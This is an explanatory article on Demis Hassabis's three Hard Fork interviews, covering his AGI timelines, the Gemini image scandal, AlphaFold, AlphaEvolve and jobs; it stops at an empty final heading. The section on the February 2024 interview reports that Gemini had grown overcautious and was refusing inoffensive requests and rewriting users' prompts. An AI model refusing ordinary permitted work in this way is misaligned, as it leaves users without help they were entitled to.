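# Demis Hassabis on Hard Fork: his interviews with Kevin Roose and Casey Newton

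## The three conversations and the people in them

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind and ran it, first as a start-up and then inside Google, until August 2026. Between February 2024 and November 2025 he gave three interviews to *Hard Fork*, a weekly technology podcast from The New York Times. He predicted when machines would match the human mind and described what he expected to follow. The hosts pressed him on jobs, safety and Google's rivals.

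Hassabis came to AI through games. As a boy he played chess for England's junior teams and expected to make a career of it. He later designed video games, took a doctorate in neuroscience, and in 2010 founded DeepMind in London with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. McDowell (2026), writing up an interview at Stanford's business school, reports the plan Hassabis pitched to investors that year: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." Google bought the company in 2014. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini family of general AI models. In 2024 Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

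Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. All three *Hard Fork* interviews took place before this change, when Hassabis was responsible for Google's AI products as well as its research, so the hosts asked him about both that week's release and humanity's long-term future.

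Kevin Roose is a technology columnist at the Times. Casey Newton writes Platformer, a newsletter about the technology industry. Their show normally comes out on Fridays and combines an interview with the hosts' discussion of the week's news, much of it joking. Newton had spoken with Hassabis once before the first episode, in a half-hour video call in December 2023, just before the first Gemini release.

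### AGI, timelines and scaling

Much of the conversation is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means AI as general as human intelligence. Unlike a chess program, an AGI could take on any kind of mental work. People in the field disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as AGI, and Hassabis sets a high standard, requiring it to do everything the human brain can. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, given as a single year or a range. Two people who expect much the same machines can still forecast different dates because they mean different things by AGI.

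Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, more training data and a larger network, without a fundamentally new design. If scaling is enough to reach AGI, the date depends mostly on chips, electricity and money; otherwise it depends on discoveries, which nobody can schedule. Hassabis has consistently declined to choose between scaling and new discoveries. When Newton asked him in the December 2023 call whether the next Gemini needed only more data and computing power or some new breakthrough, he said it needed both and that there was "a lot more juice left" in scaling, according to Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*. He gave a similar answer to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the week of his first *Hard Fork* interview. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who took notes on both conversations in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, understood him to be dividing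 DeepMind's effort roughly in half between scaling and new ideas.

### February 2024 and the Gemini images

The first interview, Hard Fork's *Demis Hassabis on the Path From Chatbots to A.G.I.* (2024), came out on Friday 23 February 2024 and filled the whole episode of just under 57 minutes. Google had released two sets of models in the previous week or so. Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and Google had tested it with ten million. That is enough for a very long book or an entire film, according to Shortform's partial summary of the episode (2024). Gemma was a set of much smaller models that developers could download and run on a laptop.

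Only the opening part of the discussion was about the models. Judging by the chapter marks on the video version, Hard Fork's *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI* (2024), about 21 of the interview's 49 minutes covered AGI, how society should prepare for it, whether it would concentrate power, and Hassabis's p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. Other chapters cover open-source models, the public's dislike of AI, and curing diseases.

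One short chapter, about 90 seconds long, concerns a scandal that was still unfolding. Three weeks earlier, Google had given the Gemini chatbot the ability to create pictures, including of people. Users on X then began posting the results. Gemini seemed to refuse every request for an image of a white man, and it produced people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. That week, Newton explained in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* that the chatbot was rewriting users' requests to make the images more diverse. He thought there were respectable reasons for this, since a chatbot with users worldwide rarely has information about who is asking or whom they expect to see, and the pictures it was trained on carry the biases of the culture that made them. OpenAI's image generator edited requests in a similar way. But a request for German soldiers of the 1930s leaves little room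 for variety, and Newton called a result with no white soldiers an obvious factual error.

Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, conceded in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some of the images were inaccurate or even offensive. He gave two causes, which Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* sets out. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious over time and was refusing inoffensive requests.

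What Hassabis said about it on the show is recorded in writing mainly in a paraphrase by Mowshowitz, who heard a generic answer to the effect that the system should do what the user wants and that this had been dumb. Mowshowitz thought Hassabis probably believed it. The timing limits what anyone can read into the reply, because Roose and Newton recorded the interview on Wednesday, the day Google's communications team admitted on X that the feature was "missing the mark". Google suspended Gemini's images of people altogether on Thursday morning, so the hosts had no chance to ask about that decision. The episode appeared on Friday with a note about the suspension.

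### May and November 2025

Hassabis, by then a Nobel laureate, returned to Hard Fork fifteen months later for *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future*, published on 23 May 2025. Roose and Newton recorded the 74-minute episode at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, the day after the main presentation at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. They first discussed the announcements, including a new AI search mode and a video generator that also produces sound. The interview that followed is the broadest of the three. It covers AGI, a self-improving programming system called AlphaEvolve, safety, export controls, China, what children should study, what will happen to jobs, and whether a machine could write a novel with a soul.

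Before discussing Google's announcements, the hosts made two disclosures. The Times, which employs Roose, is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, two of Google's competitors, over the use of its articles to train AI systems. Newton's boyfriend works at Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini, but Google has invested in the company and gains when it does well. Neither tie gives the hosts an obvious reason to go easy on Hassabis or to be hard on him. The ties are most relevant when the conversation turns to how the companies compare. Roose also said that Newton had signed up for Google's new $250-a-month subscription during the presentation. Newton defended the purchase by saying that a reporter who covers these models every day needs the latest ones.

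The third conversation was much shorter and narrower in purpose. Hard Fork's *Google's Gemini 3 Is Here* (2025) appeared on Tuesday 18 November 2025, outside the show's usual schedule, because Gemini 3 was coming out that day. Google had briefed the hosts in advance, and they recorded the interview before the launch. Hassabis appeared with Josh Woodward, the vice president responsible for Google Labs and the Gemini app. According to a timed summary of the episode, the interview starts after eight minutes and reaches its last topic, what to show one's family at Thanksgiving, before the 25-minute mark. In between, the two executives discussed the model's reasoning and coding, its cost, AI companions, Google's competitors and whether AI investment had become a bubble.

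### What launch-day access buys, and its price

Every one of these interviews fell within days of a Google release. The timing gives Google a large audience when it has something to promote, and gives the hosts access to the person in charge when listeners are most curious about him. In November, the advance briefing also let the hosts describe the new model, Gemini 3 Pro, on the day it came out. They could report that it scored 37.5 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, up from 21.6 percent for its predecessor.

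But those were Google's figures. Roose and Newton had not yet tested the model and planned to do so after its release. In December 2023, Newton had likewise warned his readers that it was difficult to compare the first Gemini with its rivals because he hadn't used it. An interviewer who talks to a company before a launch can question its claims but can't ask about failures, because hardly anyone outside the company has had the chance to find them. The image feature behind the scandal, by contrast, had been public for three weeks, so the hosts had something specific to ask about.

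A launch also leaves less time for other subjects. In February 2024, the chapters on AGI and how to prepare for it last about nine minutes. The equivalent segment in November 2025 lasts roughly a minute and a half, and the summary of that episode has no segment on safety. This is partly because the later interview was shorter and had two guests. Hassabis says far more about risk in the two earlier conversations.

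The hosts also had an incentive to stay on good terms with Google so that they would be invited back. Introducing the May interview, Roose joked to Newton that "we behaved ourselves" at the conference, because Google had made Hassabis available. There is little sign that this incentive softened the coverage. Newton called Google's diversity effort disastrous in his column on the images, in the same week that he was promoting the first interview, and Hassabis still came back. Google also had other outlets to choose from. *Demis Hassabis on Gemini 3, world models, and the AI bubble* (Heath, 2025) describes a video call with Hassabis on the day before the Gemini 3 launch.

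Mowshowitz had a different complaint about the February 2024 interview: he thought the hosts had mostly asked the wrong questions and received answers that Hassabis had presumably given many times. He preferred Patel's interview, in which Patel asked what Hassabis would have to observe before he halted the training of the next Gemini as too dangerous. The criticism is fair from someone who follows the field closely, but *Hard Fork* has a general audience, and many listeners were probably hearing the standard answers for the first time. There is also some value in having those answers on record at three dates.

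### Transcripts, and the question of 2026

How exactly one can quote Hassabis depends on the episode. The podcast app Metacast has a full, software-generated transcript of the May 2025 episode, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. It does not label the speakers. A reader can usually tell Hassabis from his hosts, but often cannot tell Roose from Newton unless one addresses the other by name. The transcript also gets proper names wrong, turning Hassabis into "Asabas" and, at one point, AlphaFold into "AlphaFile". A few errors change the meaning. Where Hassabis speaks of DeepMind's record of great breakthroughs and the possibility that AGI will need another, the transcript reads "I would back off to do that", but he almost certainly said "back us". Important passages are worth checking against the video.

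No full transcript of the other two episodes has turned up. The sources for February 2024 are the chapter marks, Mowshowitz's notes and the Shortform summary, which is incomplete and adds counterarguments that do not come from the show. The source for November 2025 is the timed summary. It spells SIMA, the name of a DeepMind agent that plays video games, as "Simmer", which suggests that it too is based on automatic transcription. These sources are enough to establish which subjects came up and roughly what Hassabis said, but not his exact words.

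Hassabis does not appear to have returned to *Hard Fork* in 2026, though only a complete list of the year's episodes could confirm this. He continued to give interviews elsewhere. In the conversation at Stanford that McDowell wrote up in June, he told the university's president, Jonathan Levin, that the broad arcs of the 2010 plan had gone "unbelievably well".

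## When AGI will arrive and what is still missing

The plan that Hassabis pitched in 2010 had AGI arriving in 2030. His co-founder Shane Legg predicted that it would take 20 years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Hassabis has measured his forecasts against that date ever since, and he told Roose and Newton in both 2024 and 2025 that DeepMind was on track. In 2026 he brought his forecast forward, and by October he expected AGI in two to three years, slightly ahead of the original plan.

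### The forecasts in calendar years

Hassabis usually predicts when AGI will arrive by giving a number of years from the day he is speaking, so repeating the same forecast pushes the date back. In May 2023 he told a Wall Street Journal conference that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", as Fortune (2023) reported. Nine months later, on *Hard Fork*, he said he wouldn't be surprised to see it within the next decade or sooner, in Shortform's paraphrase. This is a weak commitment, because he could have said it while thinking AGI would probably take longer. He was more exact in May 2025, when he told *Hard Fork* that AGI was probably five to ten years away. In November 2025 he said that Gemini 3 had not changed this range, according to the summary of that *Hard Fork* episode.

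Elsewhere in 2026, he predicted that AGI would arrive sooner. On the podcast 20VC he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), dates that remark to April and reports that he considered computing power the biggest bottleneck. At Stanford in May he gave 2030, plus or minus a year (the automatic transcript McDowell published has "20, 30"). He told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO*, that he still broadly expected 2030 but that 2029 was now possible. When he gave up the chief executive's job in August, he called AGI "close at hand", as ANI reported in *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026). The forecast of two to three years comes from a Wall Street Journal profile in October. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the paper, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'* (2026).

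| When he spoke | Forecast | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 (DeepMind's plan) | about 20 years | about 2030 |
| May 2023 | a few years, maybe within a decade | by 2033 |
| February 2024, *Hard Fork* | within a decade or sooner | by 2034 |
| May 2025, *Hard Fork* | most likely five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| November 2025, *Hard Fork* | five to ten years | late 2030 to late 2035 |
| April 2026 | very good chance within five years | by 2031 |
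| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

In May 2025 Hassabis said that his timeline had been "pretty consistent" since 2010. The early end of his ranges supports this, since it was about 2030 in both 2025 interviews and moved only to 2029 the following May. But 2030 was the first year of the range he gave the hosts, and the middle was 2032 or 2033. By his own estimate, DeepMind was therefore more likely to miss 2030 than to meet it, though only by a few years. That is still a good record for a forecast from 2010, when most people in the field thought AGI was many decades away.

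The late end of his range has been much less stable. Between 2023 and 2025 it moved from 2033 to 2034 to 2035, always staying a decade away. It then fell by about six years between November 2025 and October 2026. In April 2026, The Decoder reports, Hassabis presented his five-year estimate as the same one DeepMind had held since 2010. Yet five months earlier, five years had been the near edge of his likely range, and now he saw a very good chance that AGI would come sooner than that. By October he was openly saying that he had updated.

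### Brin and the charge of sandbagging

The most direct challenge to Hassabis's timeline came from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had come back to the office to work on AI. On a panel the day before the May 2025 interview, Brin expected AGI before 2030 and Hassabis just after. Brin accused him of sandbagging, or deliberately giving a late estimate in order to beat it. The hosts observed that the two men presumably had the same information and roadmaps, and asked what one was seeing that the other wasn't.

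Hassabis replied that there was little difference between just before 2030 and just after. He said that nobody can make precise predictions five to ten years out, and that he didn't know how many more breakthroughs AGI would need. He added that people define AGI differently and that his own definition is strict.

The first point is weaker than it sounds. If most of the probability lay between 2030 and 2035, Hassabis's central estimate was some years later than Brin's, and the gap looks small only at the earliest part of that range. The definition of AGI better explains the difference. Hassabis did not name anything on the roadmap that he and Brin judged differently.

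In the October 2026 forecast, Hassabis joins Brin in expecting AGI before 2030. He may have been padding his earlier estimate, but he may also have learned something since. His remarks at Stanford support the second explanation. He said that AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, had become genuinely useful that year, and that several things he had thought were further off had already arrived. His incentives had also changed. He told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" language to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously, and a nearer date serves that purpose better.

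Later in the May 2025 interview, the hosts returned to Brin. The Times had reported on a memo in which he told Google employees that they were in the home stretch and should be back in the office, working all the time. The hosts asked Hassabis whether he felt the same. "We are past the middle game," he said, using a chess term, and AGI was "coming into view". He also said that two, five and ten years were all short, given the size of the change he expected.

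### A strict definition and two gaps

Hassabis would call a machine AGI only if it could do anything a human brain could do, even in theory. He told the hosts that a machine that only matched a typical person would be "obviously very economically important", but he would not call it AGI. No individual can do everything that human brains have done, so his standard includes the abilities of the best physicists and composers.

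The standard helps explain why his dates were later than his competitors'. A 2025 profile in TIME called his range of five to ten years rather pessimistic for the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted AGI within Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said it could come as early as 2026. Kanchwala quotes Amodei as expecting AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". That standard is also demanding, but a system could meet it without making a discovery on the scale of relativity.

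Hassabis said the systems of May 2025 lacked invention and consistency. Solving a mathematical conjecture was "pretty good", he said, but coming up with one as significant as the Riemann hypothesis would be much harder. He also said a general system should be consistent enough across everything it does that even top experts would find it very difficult to spot a flaw, especially a trivial one. At the time, he said, an average person could easily find one.

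Hassabis has kept making these criticisms of current models even as his predicted dates for AGI have changed. According to *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, he still said in October 2026 that AGI would have to differ from existing models by thinking consistently and offering original ideas.

### Invention, after the Riemann proof

Hassabis's example soon became practical. The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that Riemann found the pattern depends on what is now called the zeta function. If the hypothesis is true, mathematicians can estimate how many primes there are up to a given number about as accurately as possible.

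On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and confirmed the next day that the steps were valid, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

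Claude contributed ideas as well as details. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he set the direction by combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and finding the right place to apply them. Claude then "far outpaced" him. As an example, he cites an older argument that settles a related problem using multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating that argument with an extraordinarily long chain of operations called theta lifts, with about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

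So by late 2026 an AI could invent a method that surprised experts. But it had not chosen the problem, which is the part Hassabis ranked higher. His ranking is open to question, at least for this example, because Riemann posed the question as an aside in a paper about something else, and answering it took 167 years. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the 1859 passage, in which Riemann calls his conjecture "very probable" and says that he has put aside the search for a proof after "some fleeting vain attempts" because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose.

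The ranking makes more sense as a claim about machines. An AI can attempt a very large number of proofs and learn which ones work because a computer can check them, but no program can check whether a question is worth asking, and mathematicians may need decades to find out. Hassabis acknowledged a similar limit in the same interview when he said that AlphaEvolve was still confined to fields such as mathematics and coding, where answers are provably correct.

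He has since proposed a test of invention that does have a known answer. In what he calls the Einstein Test, researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, to keep the answer out of its training data, and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The research group Epoch AI ran a more modest experiment with a similar design, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a way of training AI that was as good as a recent human method they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

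The Epoch AI result is stronger evidence for the invention gap Hassabis describes than the Riemann proof is against it, because inventing a training method is closer to open-ended research than proving a statement someone else has written down. But the result covers only one task, and the models that failed it were no longer the newest when Epoch AI published.

The proof is also a reason to treat forecasts, including Hassabis's, with caution. Mowshowitz notes that a week before the announcement, users of the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. He concedes that many of them don't update their forecasts often, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.

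### Consistency

In spring 2026, Hassabis was calling existing models "jagged intelligences". He said on 20VC that they could be amazing when a user posed a question one way, then fail at something elementary when the user worded it slightly differently.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of small interactive environments, show how fast models are improving and what they still lack. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments, while the leading models scored under 1 percent, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A thirty-point difference for the same model on the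 same test is close to what Hassabis means by inconsistency. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

Other measurements capture how much AI can do better than how reliably it does it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, two months before Hassabis described the gap to the hosts. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks by November 2026, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. This growth makes his shorter timeline easier to believe. But a model at its time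 horizon still fails half the time, and most of these tasks involve software, whereas Hassabis wants a system whose mistakes experts would struggle to find in any field.

### Steady progress or a sudden leap

In May 2025, the hosts asked whether the gaps would close through gains of 2 to 5 percent with each new model, or whether a breakthrough would set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. "I think it could be both," Hassabis said. He said DeepMind was pushing hard on scaling, and that even this supposedly incremental work required a lot of innovation in how models are trained and how they use computing power when answering. The company was also pursuing more speculative research, with AlphaEvolve as a possible example. He said the two support each other because better base models give researchers more to build on.

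The hosts also asked Hassabis about an argument by the journalist Karen Hao, who had recently written a book about AI. She thinks the industry could do without enormous general models, since a narrow system like AlphaFold does valuable work with far less energy and computing power. Hassabis replied that he also wanted more narrow systems, but that companies need large models to train good small ones.

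Both answers were about research strategy and left open how fast progress would be once the breakthroughs came. Hassabis was more specific a year later, when he told Axios that the leading laboratories were all focused on AI that improves itself but had so far achieved only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers more productive.

Hassabis's account of what is missing has grown more detailed. In February 2024, by Shortform's paraphrase, he thought existing techniques might stall without innovation worthy of a Nobel Prize. In November 2025, according to the episode summary, he expected to need one or two more significant breakthroughs, possibly involving world models, which learn how an environment behaves and what will happen next in it. Two months later he said that continuous learning "has not been cracked yet" and that memory also needed work, as Kantrowitz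 reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026). On 20VC that spring he listed continuous learning, long-term planning, memory and consistency, and said that scaling still brought gains, though somewhat smaller ones than at the start.

Hassabis listed more missing pieces in the same months that he moved his AGI forecast closer. The pieces overlap, and a single advance in memory might help with several of them. He also told Axios that he had become more confident that the industry was on the right technical path, which could explain why he expected AGI sooner despite the longer list.

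## Science, jobs and public opinion

Hassabis thinks people can benefit from AI before AGI arrives, and his usual example is AlphaFold. On *Hard Fork* he used it to argue that AI would soon produce new medicines, and the hosts later used it to question why his company builds such large models.

### AlphaFold and the first drugs

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which biologists can write as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold takes the string and predicts the shape. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, put the number of ways an average protein could fold at roughly 10³⁰⁰, far too many to try one by one. AlphaFold instead learned patterns from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over several decades, and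 it can predict a new one in seconds. DeepMind ran it on all 200 million known proteins and put the results in a free database. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reports that more than three million researchers use the system.

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing its behaviour, so knowing the protein's shape helps chemists design them. AlphaFold 2, the version that made AlphaFold famous, predicted only a static shape. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how two molecules fit together, including a protein and a potential drug. Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company that Hassabis founded in 2021 to design medicines, has since built its own system, and reported in February 2026 that it had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how proteins and small molecules bind. But a molecule that binds well can still be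 unsafe or fail to help patients, and companies need human trials to find out.

According to Shortform's paraphrase, Hassabis told Hard Fork in February 2024 that AI-designed drugs would soon enter clinical trials. In July 2025 Isomorphic's president, Colin Murdoch, said that the company was preparing its first human trials (Nolan, 2025). In January 2026 Hassabis expected them by the end of the year. When Isomorphic raised $5 billion on 17 November, he would not give Bloomberg a new date. He said that the company's regulatory submissions were on track and that it would have more to announce in 2027 (Dina, 2026). In the funding announcement, he still described the first programmes as heading "towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

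Isomorphic was therefore still preparing for its first trial 33 months after the *Hard Fork* forecast, with six weeks left to meet the January target. Shortform's paraphrase does not specify whose drugs Hassabis meant, and the forecast is more accurate if applied to the whole industry. By July 2026 other companies had enough AI-discovered drugs in trials for Bilodeau to write *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). But Dina notes that no regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by November.

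Isomorphic has more than 20 programmes under way, and Hassabis wants a platform that can produce "hundreds of drugs a year". He told Fortune that moving the search for drugs from the laboratory to computers could make it 1,000 times more efficient. Even if he is right, doctors will still need to test each drug in patients. Faster design could give a company more and better candidates without making those tests much shorter.

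### Hao's case for smaller models

AlphaFold was also the hosts' best example when they raised Karen Hao's argument against enormous general models. They pointed out that DeepMind had built AlphaFold without "a huge behemoth of a model" or the energy and new data centres such models require.

Hassabis replied that companies need large models to train good small ones. His argument depends on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Google makes its fast, cheap Flash models this way. He also wanted specialised systems, telling Hard Fork, "It's not an either or in my mind."

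A company that wants a small general model may have to build a large one first and then distil it. That argument doesn't apply to AlphaFold, which learned from laboratory data. Hao is right about that example, and Hassabis largely agreed with her. He did not address the energy or the data centres.

He could have made a stronger argument. In the conversation with Manyika, he listed what makes a scientific problem suitable for current techniques: a huge number of possible solutions, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding had all of these, including decades of measurements that others had already paid for. Many other problems lack at least one, and a general model can bring knowledge from elsewhere to a field with little data of its own. His real disagreement with Hao is over how often that justifies the cost, a question the interview did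 not reach.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google announced a week before the interview, gives some support to the case for large models. It improves computer programs by trial and selection. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the process:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results.
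2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other past attempts and their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes specific edits to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it automatically.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the cycle repeats.

The database favours programs that score well but also keeps a variety of approaches, so the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. A program can start out very crude, as long as it runs.

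One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. AI models spend much of their computing time on this operation. The ordinary method needs 64 multiplications for two 4-by-4 matrices, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4-by-4 matrix as four 2-by-2 blocks and applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, which include ordinary numbers.

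It did so by improving a program that searches for multiplication methods. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points, then checked the fewest multiplications its methods needed and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the numbers in each method to whole or half numbers to make sure the method was exact. The winning program took 15 rounds of changes. Mathematicians can apply the new method to blocks of larger matrices, which they could not do with earlier methods that used fewer than 49 multiplications. The savings grow with size. Multiplying two 16-by-16 matrices takes 48 × 48 = 2,304 multiplications instead of 2,401, or 4 percent fewer.

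Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. It did worse on the matrix task when they restricted it to a small language model. This result is better evidence for large models than anything Hassabis told the hosts in answer to Hao, though it comes from tasks where a computer can check the results.

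AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google had used the rule for over a year before it announced AlphaEvolve, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The system also sped up an important part of the code that trains Gemini by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. These percentages are small, but Google spends a great deal on computing. Hassabis told the hosts that AlphaEvolve was "not creating any kind of step changes". Google has since begun marketing it to other businesses, and Google Cloud suggests uses such as molecular simulation and planning delivery routes.

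On the show, he described the mechanism differently from the paper. He said the faster Gemini model, Flash, generates possibilities, and the more capable Pro model critiques them and decides which should go forward. In the paper, both models propose changes, with Flash supplying many ideas and Pro occasional better ones, and the scoring function does most of the selecting. Users can optionally have a language model judge qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. Hassabis did mention an evaluation function moments earlier, so he may have been shortening the explanation.

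One of the hosts then described AlphaEvolve as something like an autonomous research organisation, with some AIs producing hypotheses and others testing and supervising them. Hassabis replied that the process was not yet fully automated and was still relatively narrow. The method of testing matters because a program that counts multiplications and checks the answer is much less likely than an AI reviewer to accept a plausible mistake. However, someone has to be able to write such a program.

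The same host had used Google's NotebookLM to turn the paper into a podcast, and was struck by the idea that DeepMind had made the model more creative by forcing it to hallucinate, or make things up. Hassabis agreed that this could be useful. He compared it to lateral thinking, in which most of the "crazy ideas" make no sense but one or two may lead to something valuable, and said that in those cases the hallucination could be called imagination instead.

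The host was probably thinking of a "hallucination loss" in the code that AlphaEvolve wrote for the matrix problem. This mathematical trick randomly replaces some of the numbers in a candidate method to widen the search. It does not make Gemini invent facts. Hassabis's general point still holds, because AlphaEvolve can tolerate bad suggestions when the evaluator throws them out, and a chatbot's user usually has no such filter.

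### The other 74 people

Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise the Gemini training code from several months of dedicated engineering to days of automated experiments. They say this lets Google's engineers concentrate on harder problems. Hassabis took a similar view of jobs in general when the hosts raised the subject.

They began with recent graduates. An article in The Atlantic had raised the possibility that AI was starting to compete with them for entry-level jobs, and young people were telling one of the hosts that careers in technology, consulting, finance or law might not last. Hassabis said he hadn't seen studies on this and didn't think there were hard numbers yet. Over the next five to ten years, he expected some jobs to disappear and more valuable, usually more interesting ones to appear, as normally happens with a major technology.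 He still advised students to learn science, mathematics and coding, and to become very good with the latest AI tools.

The host then described someone who had worked at a data science company where 75 people did a certain kind of task. At this person's new start-up, one person did it. "What are the other 74 people supposed to do?" he asked.

Hassabis said people could start companies. AI tools let people build things faster and let designers without technical training make prototypes, games and websites. He imagined that there would be fewer big teams and more small ones, and that creativity, vision and a sense of design would become more valuable.

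This may be good advice for some of the 74, but it can work for all of them only if there is an enormous amount of new work. If each new company also needs one data scientist where an old one needed 75, then 75 companies must succeed to employ the original team in the same occupation. Those companies would need customers and money, and plenty of competent data scientists don't want to run a business. Some would find different work, as people have after earlier technological changes, but Hassabis did not describe how they would make that change or support themselves in the meantime.

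His answer also conflicts with his timeline. In the same interview he estimated that AGI was five to ten years away and that the job market would follow the usual pattern over the same period. He did say that things might be different after AGI, and that anything beyond five years was very hard to predict. He now expects AGI by late 2029, so the usual pattern may last only two or three more years. A student who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 would graduate in 2030, after his expected date for AGI.

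Hassabis told the hosts that he expected "radical abundance" in the longer term, with AI helping to bring about breakthroughs in energy, materials and medicine until there were plenty of resources to go around. He said that sharing them fairly would be a political question, and that something like a "universal high income" would probably be good and necessary. He acknowledged that there would be a transition before then, but left the question of what to do about it to economists and other experts.

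In February 2026, Hassabis told Fortune that a "new golden era of discovery" would arrive in 10 to 15 years, between 2036 and 2041. If he still thinks so, his latest AGI forecast implies a gap of roughly six to twelve years between machines that can do what people do and the arrival of abundance. People who lose their jobs will need an income during those years, and governments would have to arrange it before the wealth he expects is available to pay for it.

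The hosts also asked whether he would hire as many engineers the following year. He thought so, but said it depended on how fast coding agents improved, since "they can't do things on their own" yet. Agents have since become considerably better at working on their own, as the rise in METR's time horizons shows, so his reason for expecting steady hiring is now much weaker. But employers may respond by cutting staff or by attempting more projects, so better agents alone don't determine how many jobs will be lost.

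When the hosts asked which part of the economy AGI would change last, Hassabis named work that depends on human contact and emotion, which he expected machines to be unable to do. One of the hosts instead expected it to be heavily regulated fields such as healthcare and education, where people would resist losing jobs to AI. Hassabis granted that this might happen but said society would have to weigh it against benefits such as curing diseases.

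### A hostile public and a helpful assistant

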